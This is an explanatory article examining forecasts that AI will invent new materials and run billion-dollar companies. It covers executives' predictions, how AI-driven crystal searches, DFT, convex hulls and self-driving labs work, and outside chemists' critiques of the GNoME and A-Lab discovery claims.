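# Could AI systems soon invent new materials and run large companies?

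## What is being forecast, and what would count as it happening?

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs already draft contracts, write software and suggest chemical compounds for laboratories to try. Some of the people who build these programs expect much more within a few years. One forecast is that AI will invent new materials, meaning the solids used to make batteries, magnets, computer chips and aircraft. Another is that AI will run companies worth a billion dollars or more, with very few people involved or with no person in charge. It is hard to tell whether either forecast has come true, because "invent a material" and "run a company" each cover a wide range of achievements, and AI has already managed the easiest of them.

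### The claims and their wording

The best-known forecast about companies came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Altman told Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian that a group of technology chief executives had a betting pool on the first year there would be "a one-person billion-dollar company", which "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen". Confino (2024), in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, reported the exchange in February 2024 and said it took place at a September conference. A unicorn is a start-up that investors value at $1 billion or more. Armstrong, of the newsletter Every, quotes a longer version that opens with a milder forecast of "10-person companies with billion-dollar valuations pretty soon".

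Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has forecast that the first one-person billion-dollar company will exist in 2026. According to a summary on the site daax-dev, he gave that year in 2025 when his colleague Mike Krieger asked him. He repeated the forecast at Anthropic's developer conference on 6 May 2026, where Eastern Eye quotes him as saying, "We're actually on track to achieve it." Accounts differ on the evidence he gave, which concerned two-person companies. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026), Amodei said that such companies had already passed a billion dollars in valuation, while daax-dev's summary of the same talk puts them at hundreds of millions.

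Altman has also made a stronger claim. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview on 17 October 2025 with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he said it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When Cowen suggested that this meant parts of the company, Altman replied, "No, the whole thing." He gave no year for this, but he expected AIs to mostly run one substantial OpenAI division within a "small single-digit number of years". Cowen then forecast that two or three people with AIs would run billion-dollar companies in about two and a half years (spring 2028). Altman agreed, and thought the AI could do it sooner.

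By July 2026 Altman had changed his position, telling another podcast that people "don't really want an AI CEO" (The Next Web, *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*). In the same month a start-up, Skyfall AI, advertised agents that "can run a company on their own". *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million, let its AI run much of it, and try to double the revenue in six months.

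The founders of AI materials laboratories have made fewer promises with dates. Liam Fedus, who helped to create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind, founded Periodic Labs in 2025 and raised $300 million for it. Fedus said the main objective of AI "is not to automate white-collar work" but to accelerate science (The American Bazaar, 2025). In the transcript of The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* (autumn 2025), he describes the aim as an "AI scientist" and says the test is whether the system can discover and produce a material with whatever property somebody needs. Cubuk describes the aim more modestly in Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026), where the company hopes to speed up physics research and new superconductors are "one of our goals".

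### Capability and adoption

Both forecasts depend largely on language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Developers then train these models further. For the first ChatGPT, as Fedus explains in The Cognitive Revolution, people wrote examples of good answers and then compared pairs of answers, and a second program learned from the comparisons to score new ones. An answer scored well for a friendly, helpful manner, whether or not its calculations were correct. Later models became much better at mathematics and programming once developers could score answers for correctness.

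New materials are harder to check than formal proofs. A computer can verify a proof, but 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, points out that no formal system can replace the experiment that shows whether an alloy cracks at high temperature. Fedus therefore believes that creating an AI scientist requires doing real science in a physical laboratory.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. The tools might be a web browser, a company's payment account or the software that controls a furnace. A chatbot can answer a question about suppliers, but an agent with the right tools can compare them, write to them, place an order and chase the delivery.

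Capability is what AI systems can do, and adoption is what people and firms let them do. In the October 2025 interview, Altman said that AI might soon be good at most decisions, but that society might take much longer to become comfortable with this because people trust other people far more than they trust an AI, "even if that's irrational". His change of tone in 2026 was also mostly about adoption. "The world wants to know about the person that's going to be responsible," he said. But he also mentioned a limit on capability, a kind of judgment that AIs "seem to really deeply struggle with". The distinction matters because better models could remove that weakness and still leave customers and investors wanting a human to be responsible.

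The distinction can also make a forecast hard to disprove. James Currier, a venture capitalist, told Confino in early 2024 that "the technology is waiting for us" and did not need to improve. According to Eastern Eye, Angela Jiang of Anthropic said in May 2026 that the technical capability for a solo founder to build a billion-dollar company already existed, and that the rest depended on whether the business idea caught on. They may be right, but no number of years without such a founder would disprove the claim that only the right founder is missing. Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor who studies trust in AI, gave Confino a less flattering explanation for slow adoption. He said founders will keep for themselves the tasks where a mistake could be drastic, such as reading a contract with a major client.

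### A ladder for materials

"Discovering a material" can mean any of five things, and each demands more evidence than the one above it in this table.

| Rung | What has happened | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | A calculation indicates that a compound would be stable and not break down into others | Computation alone |
| Made | A laboratory has produced a sample | Evidence that the sample has the intended structure |
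| Confirmed | Researchers have shown that the compound is new and measured the property of interest | Measurement, and a search of earlier work |
| Better | The material beats existing ones for a stated use | Comparison under the conditions of that use, including cost and durability |
| Sold | A manufacturer produces it in quantity and customers buy it | Sales |

Lithium cobalt oxide shows what the upper rungs involve. John Goodenough's group at the University of Oxford reported in 1980 that the compound gave a battery an unusually high voltage. In 1991, Sony began selling the first commercial lithium-ion batteries, which used it as an electrode material. Human chemists and engineers did all of this without needing a computer to predict the compound first.

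Periodic Labs has chosen a measure of success on the "confirmed" rung. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance below a certain temperature, and Cubuk proposes to judge the company by the highest such temperature among the materials it makes. He said the record at normal pressure was about 135 kelvin (−138 °C). Fedus hopes for 200 kelvin (−73 °C), and says the discovery would change how people see the universe "even before we make any product with it". The test is clear, but a brittle, expensive compound with no practical use could pass it.

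Much public talk of "discovery" refers to materials that have only been predicted. The American Bazaar says that GNoME, an earlier project of Cubuk's at Google DeepMind, "discovered" over two million new crystals, while 机器之心 says it predicted new stable structures. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a test from the start-up Discovered Materials, language models search for heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. Its "Materials Discovered" column counts candidates that exist only as computations. The leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 4.0 of these per run. It scored 1 in the next column, which counts candidates with a plausible route to making them, and the other six models scored 0.

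A Chinese project shows how fast the numbers can shrink from one rung to the next. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026) reports that an agent named ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 hours of processor time and predicted 68,000 possible superconductors. The research team has made four and confirmed that they superconduct, the best at up to 6.5 kelvin. That is real progress to the "confirmed" rung, but 6.5 kelvin is far below 135 kelvin. The article describes all four as brand new, but the AI designed only one from scratch. Another came from an existing database, where nobody had noticed its promise, and another emerged when the system corrected a wrong structure in a database.

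### A ladder for companies

"Running a company" stretches at least as far.

| Rung | What the AI does | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Drafts, searches and calculates when a manager asks | Every decision |
| Adviser | Recommends what to do | The choice whether to do it |
| Operator within fixed limits | Acts alone on set matters, such as refunds up to a certain sum | The limits, and everything outside them |
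| Operator under approval | Runs the business from day to day and proposes the major decisions | An approval right, which is the power to accept or block what the AI proposes |
| Holder of organisational control | Sets the aims, commits the money, appoints and dismisses, and decides what no rule or contract has settled | No final say inside the organisation |

Altman ran one of the most closely watched companies in the world, but he was still an operator under approval because other people had the power to appoint and dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave, so it was evidently open to dispute who held that power in practice. An AI chief executive with exactly Altman's powers would also be an operator under approval. Running "the whole thing", taken literally, would not amount to organisational control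 unless the board gave up its powers as well.

Amodei's forecast of a one-person company is a weaker claim about AI than it first appears, because it could come true in full without an AI ever making a major business decision. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on AI productivity* quotes him in May 2026 describing what people could do: "an enormous ability for one person or a tiny set of people". The founder would keep control of the company, and the agents could be anything from tools to operators that need human approval. Skyfall's plan is less ambitious than its slogan. The AI would take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while people gradually withdrew, but Skyfall would own the business and could presumably overrule or remove the AI.

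### Why autonomy needs a count

Autonomy is the extent to which a system keeps working towards its goal without a person stepping in. Calling a system autonomous is not very informative unless someone counts the interventions. Cowen asked Altman about a division "85 percent run by AIs", but neither said whether this meant 85 percent of the routine work or 85 percent of the decisions that could make the division fail.

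If an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a month and a person blocks one of them, a ruinous ten-year lease, the agent was 99.9 percent autonomous by count, but without the person the firm might be bankrupt. The record therefore has to include both the number of interventions and whether each was an approval, a correction, a rescue after a failure, or physical work that the agent could not do. It should also include what power people had to intervene, even if nobody used it that month.

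The count should also include people who help but are not on the payroll. Dan Sutera, a start-up founder, told Confino that some one-person unicorns may qualify only technically, because they hire contractors, and that he would "put an asterisk" next to them. Laboratory claims need a similar qualification. In the ElementsClaw project, the agent did the screening, but the research team made and tested the four compounds.

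### A billion dollars of what?

Forecasts of a "billion-dollar company" usually don't specify whether the billion is the company's valuation or its revenue. A valuation is based on a price that investors have agreed on. If a fund pays $50 million for 5 percent of a start-up, the start-up is valued at $1 billion, even if it has never sold anything. Start-ups can reach that valuation quickly. Nolan (2026), in *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status*, puts the share of European start-ups that do so within two years at one in five, presumably counting only those that reach it at all. Revenue of a billion dollars is a harder test, because customers have to pay the firm that much in a year, though the firm may still not make a profit. A New York Times article described the most publicised candidate so far, the telehealth seller MEDVi, as "a $1.8 billion company with just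 two employees", but that phrase alone doesn't make clear whether the figure is valuation or revenue. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* finds the story less promising on closer inspection.

Very small companies also reached high valuations before language models existed. Confino recalls that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. In 2008 the dating site Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit with its founder, Markus Frind, as the only employee. When Frind sold it for $575 million in 2015, it had about 75 employees. On the valuation test, then, AI has to get a company from 13 people to one, in the kind of business that already needed the fewest people. Currier and another investor, Alex Gurevich, told Confino that the first one-person unicorn would most likely sell consumer software. Currier contrasted such products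 with a carmaker like Ford, which needs separate divisions for procurement, manufacturing and sales.

If a one-person company passes a billion dollars, by valuation or by revenue, its success will be poor evidence that an AI could manage a workforce of thousands. Much of what the head of a large company does is manage people. Amodei told an interviewer in February 2026 that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on keeping Anthropic's culture good, according to Fortune, which put the company's staff at 2,500. A founder working alone with software doesn't have to do that, recruit or dismiss anyone, or settle disputes between departments.

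## How does an AI system search for a new material?

Most AI searches for materials follow a loop. Software proposes an arrangement of atoms, computes whether it would be stable and predicts its properties. If the material looks promising, a chemist or another program chooses a synthesis recipe, meaning the ingredients, equipment and conditions for making the compound. A person or a robot makes a sample, an instrument shows what it contains, and the result helps determine what to try next. Different programs handle different steps, and most of them are not language models.

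The search starts with computation because laboratories could never test every possible material. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Matbench Discovery* that experimenters have tested about 100,000 combinations of atoms and researchers have simulated about ten million. Simple chemical rules allow more than ten billion four-element compounds alone.

### Two ways to propose a crystal

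A crystal is a small block of atoms, the unit cell, that repeats in every direction. To propose one, a program has to specify the shape of the cell, the elements in it and the position of each atom.

Screening starts from known crystals and swaps their elements, which produces new compositions but never a new structure. For instance, replacing the calcium in calcium titanate with strontium gives strontium titanate. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) describes a standard program that uses a database of known crystals to estimate how likely one element is to replace another without changing the structure. Researchers then calculate the variants' properties and keep the variants that have the right ones.

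A generative model designs a crystal structure from scratch. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes MatterGen, a model trained on 607,683 stable structures. Training scrambles each structure step by step, shifting the atoms, distorting the repeating cell and hiding which element each atom is, while a neural network learns to reverse these changes. To generate a crystal, the program starts from a random structure and applies the network repeatedly until it produces a plausible one. Many image generators work on the same principle.

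Researchers can also train a generative model to produce materials with a target property. Zeni's team trained MatterGen further on structures labelled with the property they wanted, and 5,000 labelled examples were enough to shift its output towards materials that strongly resist compression. *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, in which software scores each batch of generated crystals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. This method converges on a target after about 1,000 property calculations.

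### Density functional theory and its cheaper substitutes

Whether a proposed structure is stable depends on its energy, which depends mostly on its electrons. Quantum mechanics gives an exact equation for them, but because every electron repels every other, the computation needed to solve it grows extremely fast with the number of electrons. Density functional theory (DFT) avoids most of that computation by working with the electron density, which is how much of the electron cloud is at each point in space. The density alone determines the lowest energy in principle, but nobody knows the exact formula for the part of that energy that covers the subtler ways electrons avoid one another, so physicists choose among several approximations.

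The approximations sometimes give different answers about which structure is most stable. *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization* (Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case for the compound Na₂CN₂. The most common approximation gives a slightly lower energy for a loosely packed structure that nobody has observed. All the others tested give a lower energy for the known structure, by 0.016 to 0.056 electronvolts (eV) per atom. An electronvolt is a unit of energy suited to single atoms, and a difference of a few hundredths of an electronvolt per atom often decides whether a compound counts as stable.

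Each candidate needs repeated DFT calculations because the first guess at the atoms' positions is always slightly off. The program calculates the force on each atom, moves the atoms a little, and repeats until the forces are almost zero. This process, called relaxation, can take hours per structure on a supercomputer, according to Lookman, Liu and Gao (2026) in *Materials Informatics*. Riebesell's team reports that DFT has taken up to 45 percent of the computing time on Archer2, a British national supercomputer.

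Machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are models of the forces between atoms, now do most of these calculations. They train on DFT results and then predict energies and forces directly from the positions of the atoms. *FACTO* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design from ByteDance. The program assigns each atom an energy that depends on its neighbours, adds these up, and gets the force on an atom from how the total changes when that atom moves. It is orders of magnitude faster than DFT because it never calculates the electrons. The training data still comes from DFT, but researchers run those calculations once and share the results. Many of the leading models trained on the same pool of about 113 million calculated structures.

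These models have improved quickly. The public leaderboard Matbench Discovery tests how well each model predicts, from unrelaxed crystals, which ones DFT would find stable. Of the compounds that M3GNet, a model from 2022, predicted to be stable, 44 percent were stable according to DFT. For the top model in November 2026, the figure was 93 percent, and the average error in energy had fallen from 0.075 to 0.017 eV per atom. Because the score measures agreement with DFT, a model could score perfectly and still reproduce all of DFT's errors.

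The models can also fail badly on unfamiliar chemistry. Marcial and colleagues used twelve of them in open-ended searches, each of which relaxed about 10,000 structures, starting with no information about the correct one. Nearly all the models found the most stable structure for most of the compounds. One search found a form of MgB₃C₃, a proposed superconductor, more stable than any from earlier DFT searches. But for silver perchlorate, all twelve wrongly predicted that impossible structures full of oxygen molecules would be the most stable, probably because their training data contained too few such molecules for the models to learn how they behave in solids. To guard against such errors, researchers usually use the learned model to narrow down the candidates, then check the remaining ones with DFT.

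### Energy above the hull

The relevant energy is the formation energy, which is the energy of a compound minus that of the pure elements it contains. A negative value means the compound is more stable than its separate elements. But it could still break down into other compounds, so to be stable it must also have a lower energy than every mixture of other substances with the same overall composition.

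Pure elements have a formation energy of 0 by definition. Suppose the only known compound of elements A and B is AB, with a formation energy of −0.80 eV per atom, and someone proposes A₃B. Four atoms of A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A. Half the atoms would then be at −0.80 and half at 0, an average of −0.40. On a graph of energy against composition, this is the point on the straight line from A to AB at A₃B's composition. The lines that join the most stable compounds in this way form the convex hull.

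If the DFT energy of A₃B is −0.35 eV per atom, the compound is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull and could release energy by separating into A and AB. If the energy is −0.45 eV per atom, no known mixture is more stable, and A₃B becomes part of the hull.

The hull then has a new corner, which can change whether other compounds count as stable. Suppose A₂B has an energy of −0.55. Before the discovery of A₃B at −0.45, the hull at A₂B's composition was at about −0.53, so A₂B counted as stable. Afterwards the hull there is at about −0.57, so A₂B is above it even though its own energy has not changed. "Stable" therefore means stable against the competitors calculated so far. For example, when Zeni and colleagues compared MatterGen's structures with a widely used database, the Materials Project, 13 percent fell below the hull. Against a larger collection, the figure was 3 percent.

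### Does generating beat screening?

Szymanski and Bartel took 500 new compounds from each of several methods and counted how many were on or below the hull. Element swapping did best, at 9.2 percent. MatterGen reached 3.0 percent, or 5.4 percent with more training data, and putting random elements into known structures reached 1.4 percent. Zeni's team calls 75 percent of MatterGen's structures stable, but it counts anything up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. It would have accepted A₃B at −0.35 in the example above.

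Generated crystals are also less original than the method suggests. Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, took the plausible, nearly stable crystals from five generative models and tried to reproduce each one by swapping elements in the training data. Depending on the model, 81 to 92 percent were either copies of training structures or reachable by a swap followed by relaxation. Chemistry partly explains this, since the same test gave 94 percent for crystals that the researchers had held back from the same database. It explains less well why MatterGen produced no cubic crystal that passed as new, even though its training set covered less than 5 percent of the possible cubic patterns.

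Generation has a stronger case where there are few known compounds to swap elements into. For compounds of five elements, MatterGen found more structures on the hull from about 10,000 attempts than swapping did from 70,000. Szymanski and Bartel also found generative models better at hitting a target property, provided that enough labelled examples exist. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025), a comparison of crystal generators, reports that with either approach, the further a method strays from known compounds, the more of its proposals are unstable. So a group that wants many stable compounds with little computation should probably start with swaps, and one with an unusual target has more reason to generate. In either case, a learned potential can discard most of the failures before anyone runs DFT.

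The next step is to predict the properties of the remaining candidates. DFT can calculate some properties directly. For example, to find how strongly a crystal resists compression, Szymanski and Bartel calculate its energy at seven volumes between 97 and 103 percent of normal and fit a curve. Learned models are faster but less accurate, especially where data are scarce. The model that Szymanski and Bartel used to predict resistance to compression was trained on only 2,041 examples. An application may also require more than the calculated property. Zeni and colleagues point out that a superhard material must resist shear as well as compression, and that a permanent magnet must stay magnetic at its working temperature.

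### Why a stable crystal may be impossible to make

Standard hull calculations describe a perfect crystal at absolute zero (−273 °C), but many solids form in a furnace at several hundred degrees or more. Heat favours structures whose atoms have more ways to move and arrange themselves, so the ranking of competing compounds can change with temperature. The surrounding gas also affects which compounds are stable. *Rapid estimation of synthesizability windows of inorganic materials from first principles* (Tadge, Sanz Rodrigo and Crovetto, 2026) maps which compound is most stable at each temperature and gas pressure. On these maps, several compounds that are above the hull at absolute zero are stable under particular conditions.

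The most stable compound doesn't always form. Atoms have to travel through solid grains and gather into the first small crystals of the right kind, and a rival compound may form faster and use up the ingredients. Less stable materials can also form and last. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its atoms cannot easily rearrange. *Physical descriptor for the Gibbs energy of inorganic crystalline solids* cites an estimate that about half of the structures in the main database of experimentally known crystals are above the hull at absolute zero.

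Even so, distance from the hull is a useful first filter, because most known compounds above the hull are only slightly above it. *AI-enhanced discovery and accelerated synthesis of metal phosphosulfides* (2026) reports that chemists have made 60 percent of the screened metal phosphosulfides that lie on the hull, but only 3 percent of those between 0.05 and 0.1 eV per atom above it. These figures probably exaggerate the hull's predictive power a little, since chemists may not have tried to make the rest, and the compounds they have made are more likely to be in the database that defines the hull. The filter also leaves many structures nearly tied. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) counts 21 structures of silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of sand, within 0.01 eV of the hull in the Materials Project, a margin smaller than the typical error of the best learned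 potential.

The hull does not show how to make a compound. Chemists often make ceramics by grinding powders together and heating them, and they have to choose the powders, their proportions, the temperature, the heating time and the surrounding gas. Some programs learn from published recipes to suggest these choices for a new compound. Others estimate whether the compound can be made at all. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026) finds that such models often overestimate the chances and are probably no more useful than rules based on calculated energies.

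### Making a sample and identifying it

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. For powders, a robot might weigh and mix the ingredients, load them into a furnace, and later grind the product and carry it to an X-ray machine. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, works roughly like this. The system then has to identify the product, and misidentifying it is worse than a failed reaction because the software will plan the next trial using the wrong result.

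The standard test is X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced layers, and X-rays have wavelengths similar to the gaps between them. Rays that bounce off successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, which follow Bragg's law:

nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. A detector records a series of peaks, whose positions reveal the spacings in the crystal and whose heights depend on which atoms sit where. With the X-rays that most laboratories use, layers 2.00 ångströms (2.00 ten-billionths of a metre) apart deflect the beam by 45.3 degrees and layers 2.02 ångströms apart deflect it by 44.8 degrees, a difference that an ordinary instrument can easily measure.

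To identify a sample, software compares its peaks with those in a reference library. The largest library, the Powder Diffraction File, dates from 1941 and holds more than a million patterns, according to Kamatchi Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026), in *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*. For a new compound, the software calculates the pattern that the proposed structure should produce, then adjusts details such as the size of the cell until the calculated and measured patterns match as closely as possible. This is called Rietveld refinement. A good fit shows that the structure is consistent with the data, but another structure may fit just as well.

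Similar compounds are easy to confuse because X-rays scatter from electrons. Iron has 26 electrons and cobalt has 27, so exchanging one for the other barely changes the heights of the peaks, and if the two atoms take up about the same space, the positions barely change either. Many candidates from screening differ from a known crystal by this kind of swap. In a mixture, a small peak from an impurity can also hide under a large one from the main product.

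A laboratory may also report a new ordered compound when it has made a disordered one that chemists already know. Suppose two metals occupy alternate layers of a crystal, so that the pattern repeats every second layer. If the metals mix at random instead, every layer is the same on average, and the pattern repeats every layer. The ordered crystal's longer repeat should produce extra X-ray diffraction peaks, but these can be too faint to see when the two metals have similar numbers of electrons. Search software is prone to the same error because DFT normally deals with ordered structures. Zeni and colleagues therefore checked MatterGen's proposals against 117,652 known disordered structures as well as ordered ones. When they made one of the proposed compounds, TaCr₂O₆, the sample came out disordered, although the target was ordered.

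### Choosing the next trial

Bayesian optimisation is a common way to choose samples when a laboratory can run only a few a day. It fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each untested option, such as a new compound or a different furnace temperature for the same compound, the model gives a mean, which is the predicted result, and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty of that prediction. The method uses both numbers to choose the next sample, because always testing the highest mean would keep the laboratory close to what it already knows, and always testing the most uncertain option would waste samples on poor prospects.

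Expected improvement is a formula that balances the two. It is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting any trial that fails to beat it as zero:

EI = (μ − f) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f) / σ

In this formula, μ is the candidate's mean, σ is its standard deviation, and f is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

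Suppose the best result so far is 11, on a scale where higher is better. Candidate P has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Then z is −0.5, Φ(z) is about 0.309 and φ(z) about 0.352, so the expected improvement is −1 × 0.309 + 2 × 0.352, or about 0.40. Candidate Q has a mean of 10.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z is −1, and its expected improvement is −0.2 × 0.159 + 0.2 × 0.242, or about 0.02. The laboratory tests P because its expected improvement is larger, even though Q has the higher mean. P has about a 31 percent chance of beating 11 and would beat it by 1.3 on average if it did, compared with a 16 percent chance and an average margin of about 0.1 for Q.

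After the test, the statistical model uses the result to update its estimates for the remaining candidates, and the loop starts again. The method depends on accurate standard deviations. If the model underestimates the uncertainty, it might give P a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2. P's score would then fall below Q's, and the laboratory would keep making small refinements to what it already has.

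### What language models add

None of the steps so far needs a language model. But researchers have traditionally had to connect the steps themselves by looking up recipes, preparing calculations and working out what went wrong. Language models can now do much of this work.

The most obvious use of AI is to read existing research. The materials literature contains roughly ten million publications, and Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues explain why older software struggled to extract recipes from it. Lithium cobalt oxide may also appear as "LCO" or "LiCoO₂". The temperature may be in the text and the composition in a table, or a paper may describe its conditions only as "standard" and refer to an earlier paper. The stated composition may be the one the chemists aimed for, which isn't necessarily what they got. Earlier programs needed hand-written rules or special training for each task, while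 a language model can often extract the details when given a plain instruction. It can still attach a temperature to the wrong step, and such an error is hard to notice once the recipe is in a database of thousands.

Language models also write and run code. A simulation needs input files, suitable settings and somebody to restart it when it fails, which has kept many experimental chemists from using the more demanding methods. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes AI agents that together perform one such type of simulation from start to finish. The simulation uses the same physics as before, but more scientists can run it.

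Planning experiments and interpreting results draw on knowledge that a Bayesian optimiser lacks. If a lithium compound keeps coming out with too little lithium, the optimiser registers a low score and tries a different temperature. A language model can suggest that some of the lithium evaporated in the furnace, as chemists have often found, and propose adding extra at the start. That explanation might be wrong, and the model can produce an equally fluent one for a sample that the X-ray software has misidentified, so the laboratory has to test the explanation too.

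Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, argue that the field is held back by the lack of a framework connecting these separate abilities to better experimental results, not by a shortage of powerful models. They propose training the whole system on whether it finds new materials that prove useful, instead of training each part on its own test. This feedback would be slow and expensive, because a single reaction can occupy a furnace for hours or days, and establishing that a material is useful can take much longer.

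## Have the materials found with AI held up?

Outside chemists checked the best-known claims that AI has found new materials and found them overstated. Often the compound was real, but chemists already knew of it or of something almost identical. The best results of 2025 and 2026 are backed by more reliable measurements, though none is close to a useful product.

### GNoME's list of stable crystals

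The largest claim came from Google DeepMind in November 2023. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a system that searched for stable crystals in repeated rounds. Software generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals and by searching from random arrangements of atoms. Neural networks predicted which candidates would be stable, DFT calculations checked the promising ones, and the results were used to train the networks for the next round. GNoME found 2.2 million structures below the hull of previously known compounds. About 381,000 of them remained on the hull after it was updated to include the new structures.

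Almost all of the materials found with AI are still only predictions. Merchant's team reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable structures GNoME predicted. This is good evidence that the calculations can pick out real compounds. But those laboratories found the compounds without GNoME, so the 736 do not count as GNoME's discoveries.

Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri, then went through the published list of 384,870 structures. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), they reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. About 11 percent of the entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium, which rules out most uses. They also picked ten entries at random and, for every one, found a known crystal with essentially the same structure. Ten is a small sample, though. If a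 quarter of the listed structures were truly new, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6 percent of the time.

Cheetham and Seshadri's broader objection is that many entries are ordered versions of known disordered crystals. GNoME's DyHo₂Rh₉ puts dysprosium and holmium in separate positions, although the two metals are so alike that they would almost certainly share the same positions. With the two mixed, the crystal has a structure already known from many other compounds. They also pointed out that nobody had shown any entry to be useful, so they called the entries "proposed compounds" instead of materials. They thought the general approach was sound, and wanted future versions to recognise near-identical elements and filter out the resulting duplicates.

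### The A-Lab's 41 "novel compounds"

In the same month, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* appeared to show that robots could turn such predictions into samples. It reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days.

The team chose targets on the hull, or within 0.01 eV per atom of it, that should survive in air. A model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target, and a second model set the temperature. Robots carried out each recipe, heating the ingredients for four hours, and software interpreted the product's X-ray pattern. If the target made up no more than half of the sample, another program identified which intermediate compounds had formed and chose new ingredients to avoid the unhelpful ones. The reaction to make CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, had stalled at two intermediates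 with little energy left to release. A route through a more reactive intermediate increased the yield by about 70 percent.

Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises their case that about two thirds of the products were more likely to be known, disordered compounds than the ordered ones the A-Lab had aimed for, and that chemists had already reported most of the rest. Other groups came to similar conclusions.

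Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) explains that the A-Lab team had used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The team removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes out of 57 targets. They then re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The team stood by 36 of the 40 and judged the other four inconclusive, because known compounds could explain their patterns equally well. The original paper's title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

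The correction does not fully resolve the dispute. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) still counts a partly disordered form of a target as a success. Leeman's group would call that a different material from the one predicted, and quite possibly a known one. By the team's own count, 36 compounds reach the "made" rung. None reaches "confirmed", because the team no longer claims they are new to science and did not measure any useful property.

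The claims about automation held up better. The survey *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that the record supports the A-Lab's ability to run a series of experiments automatically. But the software was less reliable at judging its own results, and people could confirm only nine in ten of the successes it reported. It also had limited remedies when a reaction failed. Reactions were too slow for 11 of the 17 targets it never made. Chemists would normally grind such a sample again and heat it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the A-Lab's program could not do this. When people did it by hand, they obtained two more of the targets.

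### How the A-Lab works now

By June 2026, the A-Lab had an AI agent that interpreted results and proposed the next round of experiments. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots that work through the night and reports that the laboratory runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. In its battery work, the A-Lab now identifies samples and also measures how well they conduct ions. A material needs this kind of measurement to reach the "confirmed" rung.

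People still set the direction of the research, decide what to test, improve the machines and deal with mishaps. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops, and the robots can't always restart it. The system then sends an email and a Slack message to a graduate student, who can log in remotely, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Sisson gives no figure for how often this happens, so the laboratory's speed alone doesn't show how autonomous it is.

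### MatterGen's one compound

Zeni's team at Microsoft went further than the GNoME project by making one of MatterGen's proposed materials and measuring the property they had requested. They had asked the model for a crystal with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. They chose TaCr₂O₆ from the results, made a disordered version of it and measured a bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals, about 15 percent below the target and roughly equal to that of steel.

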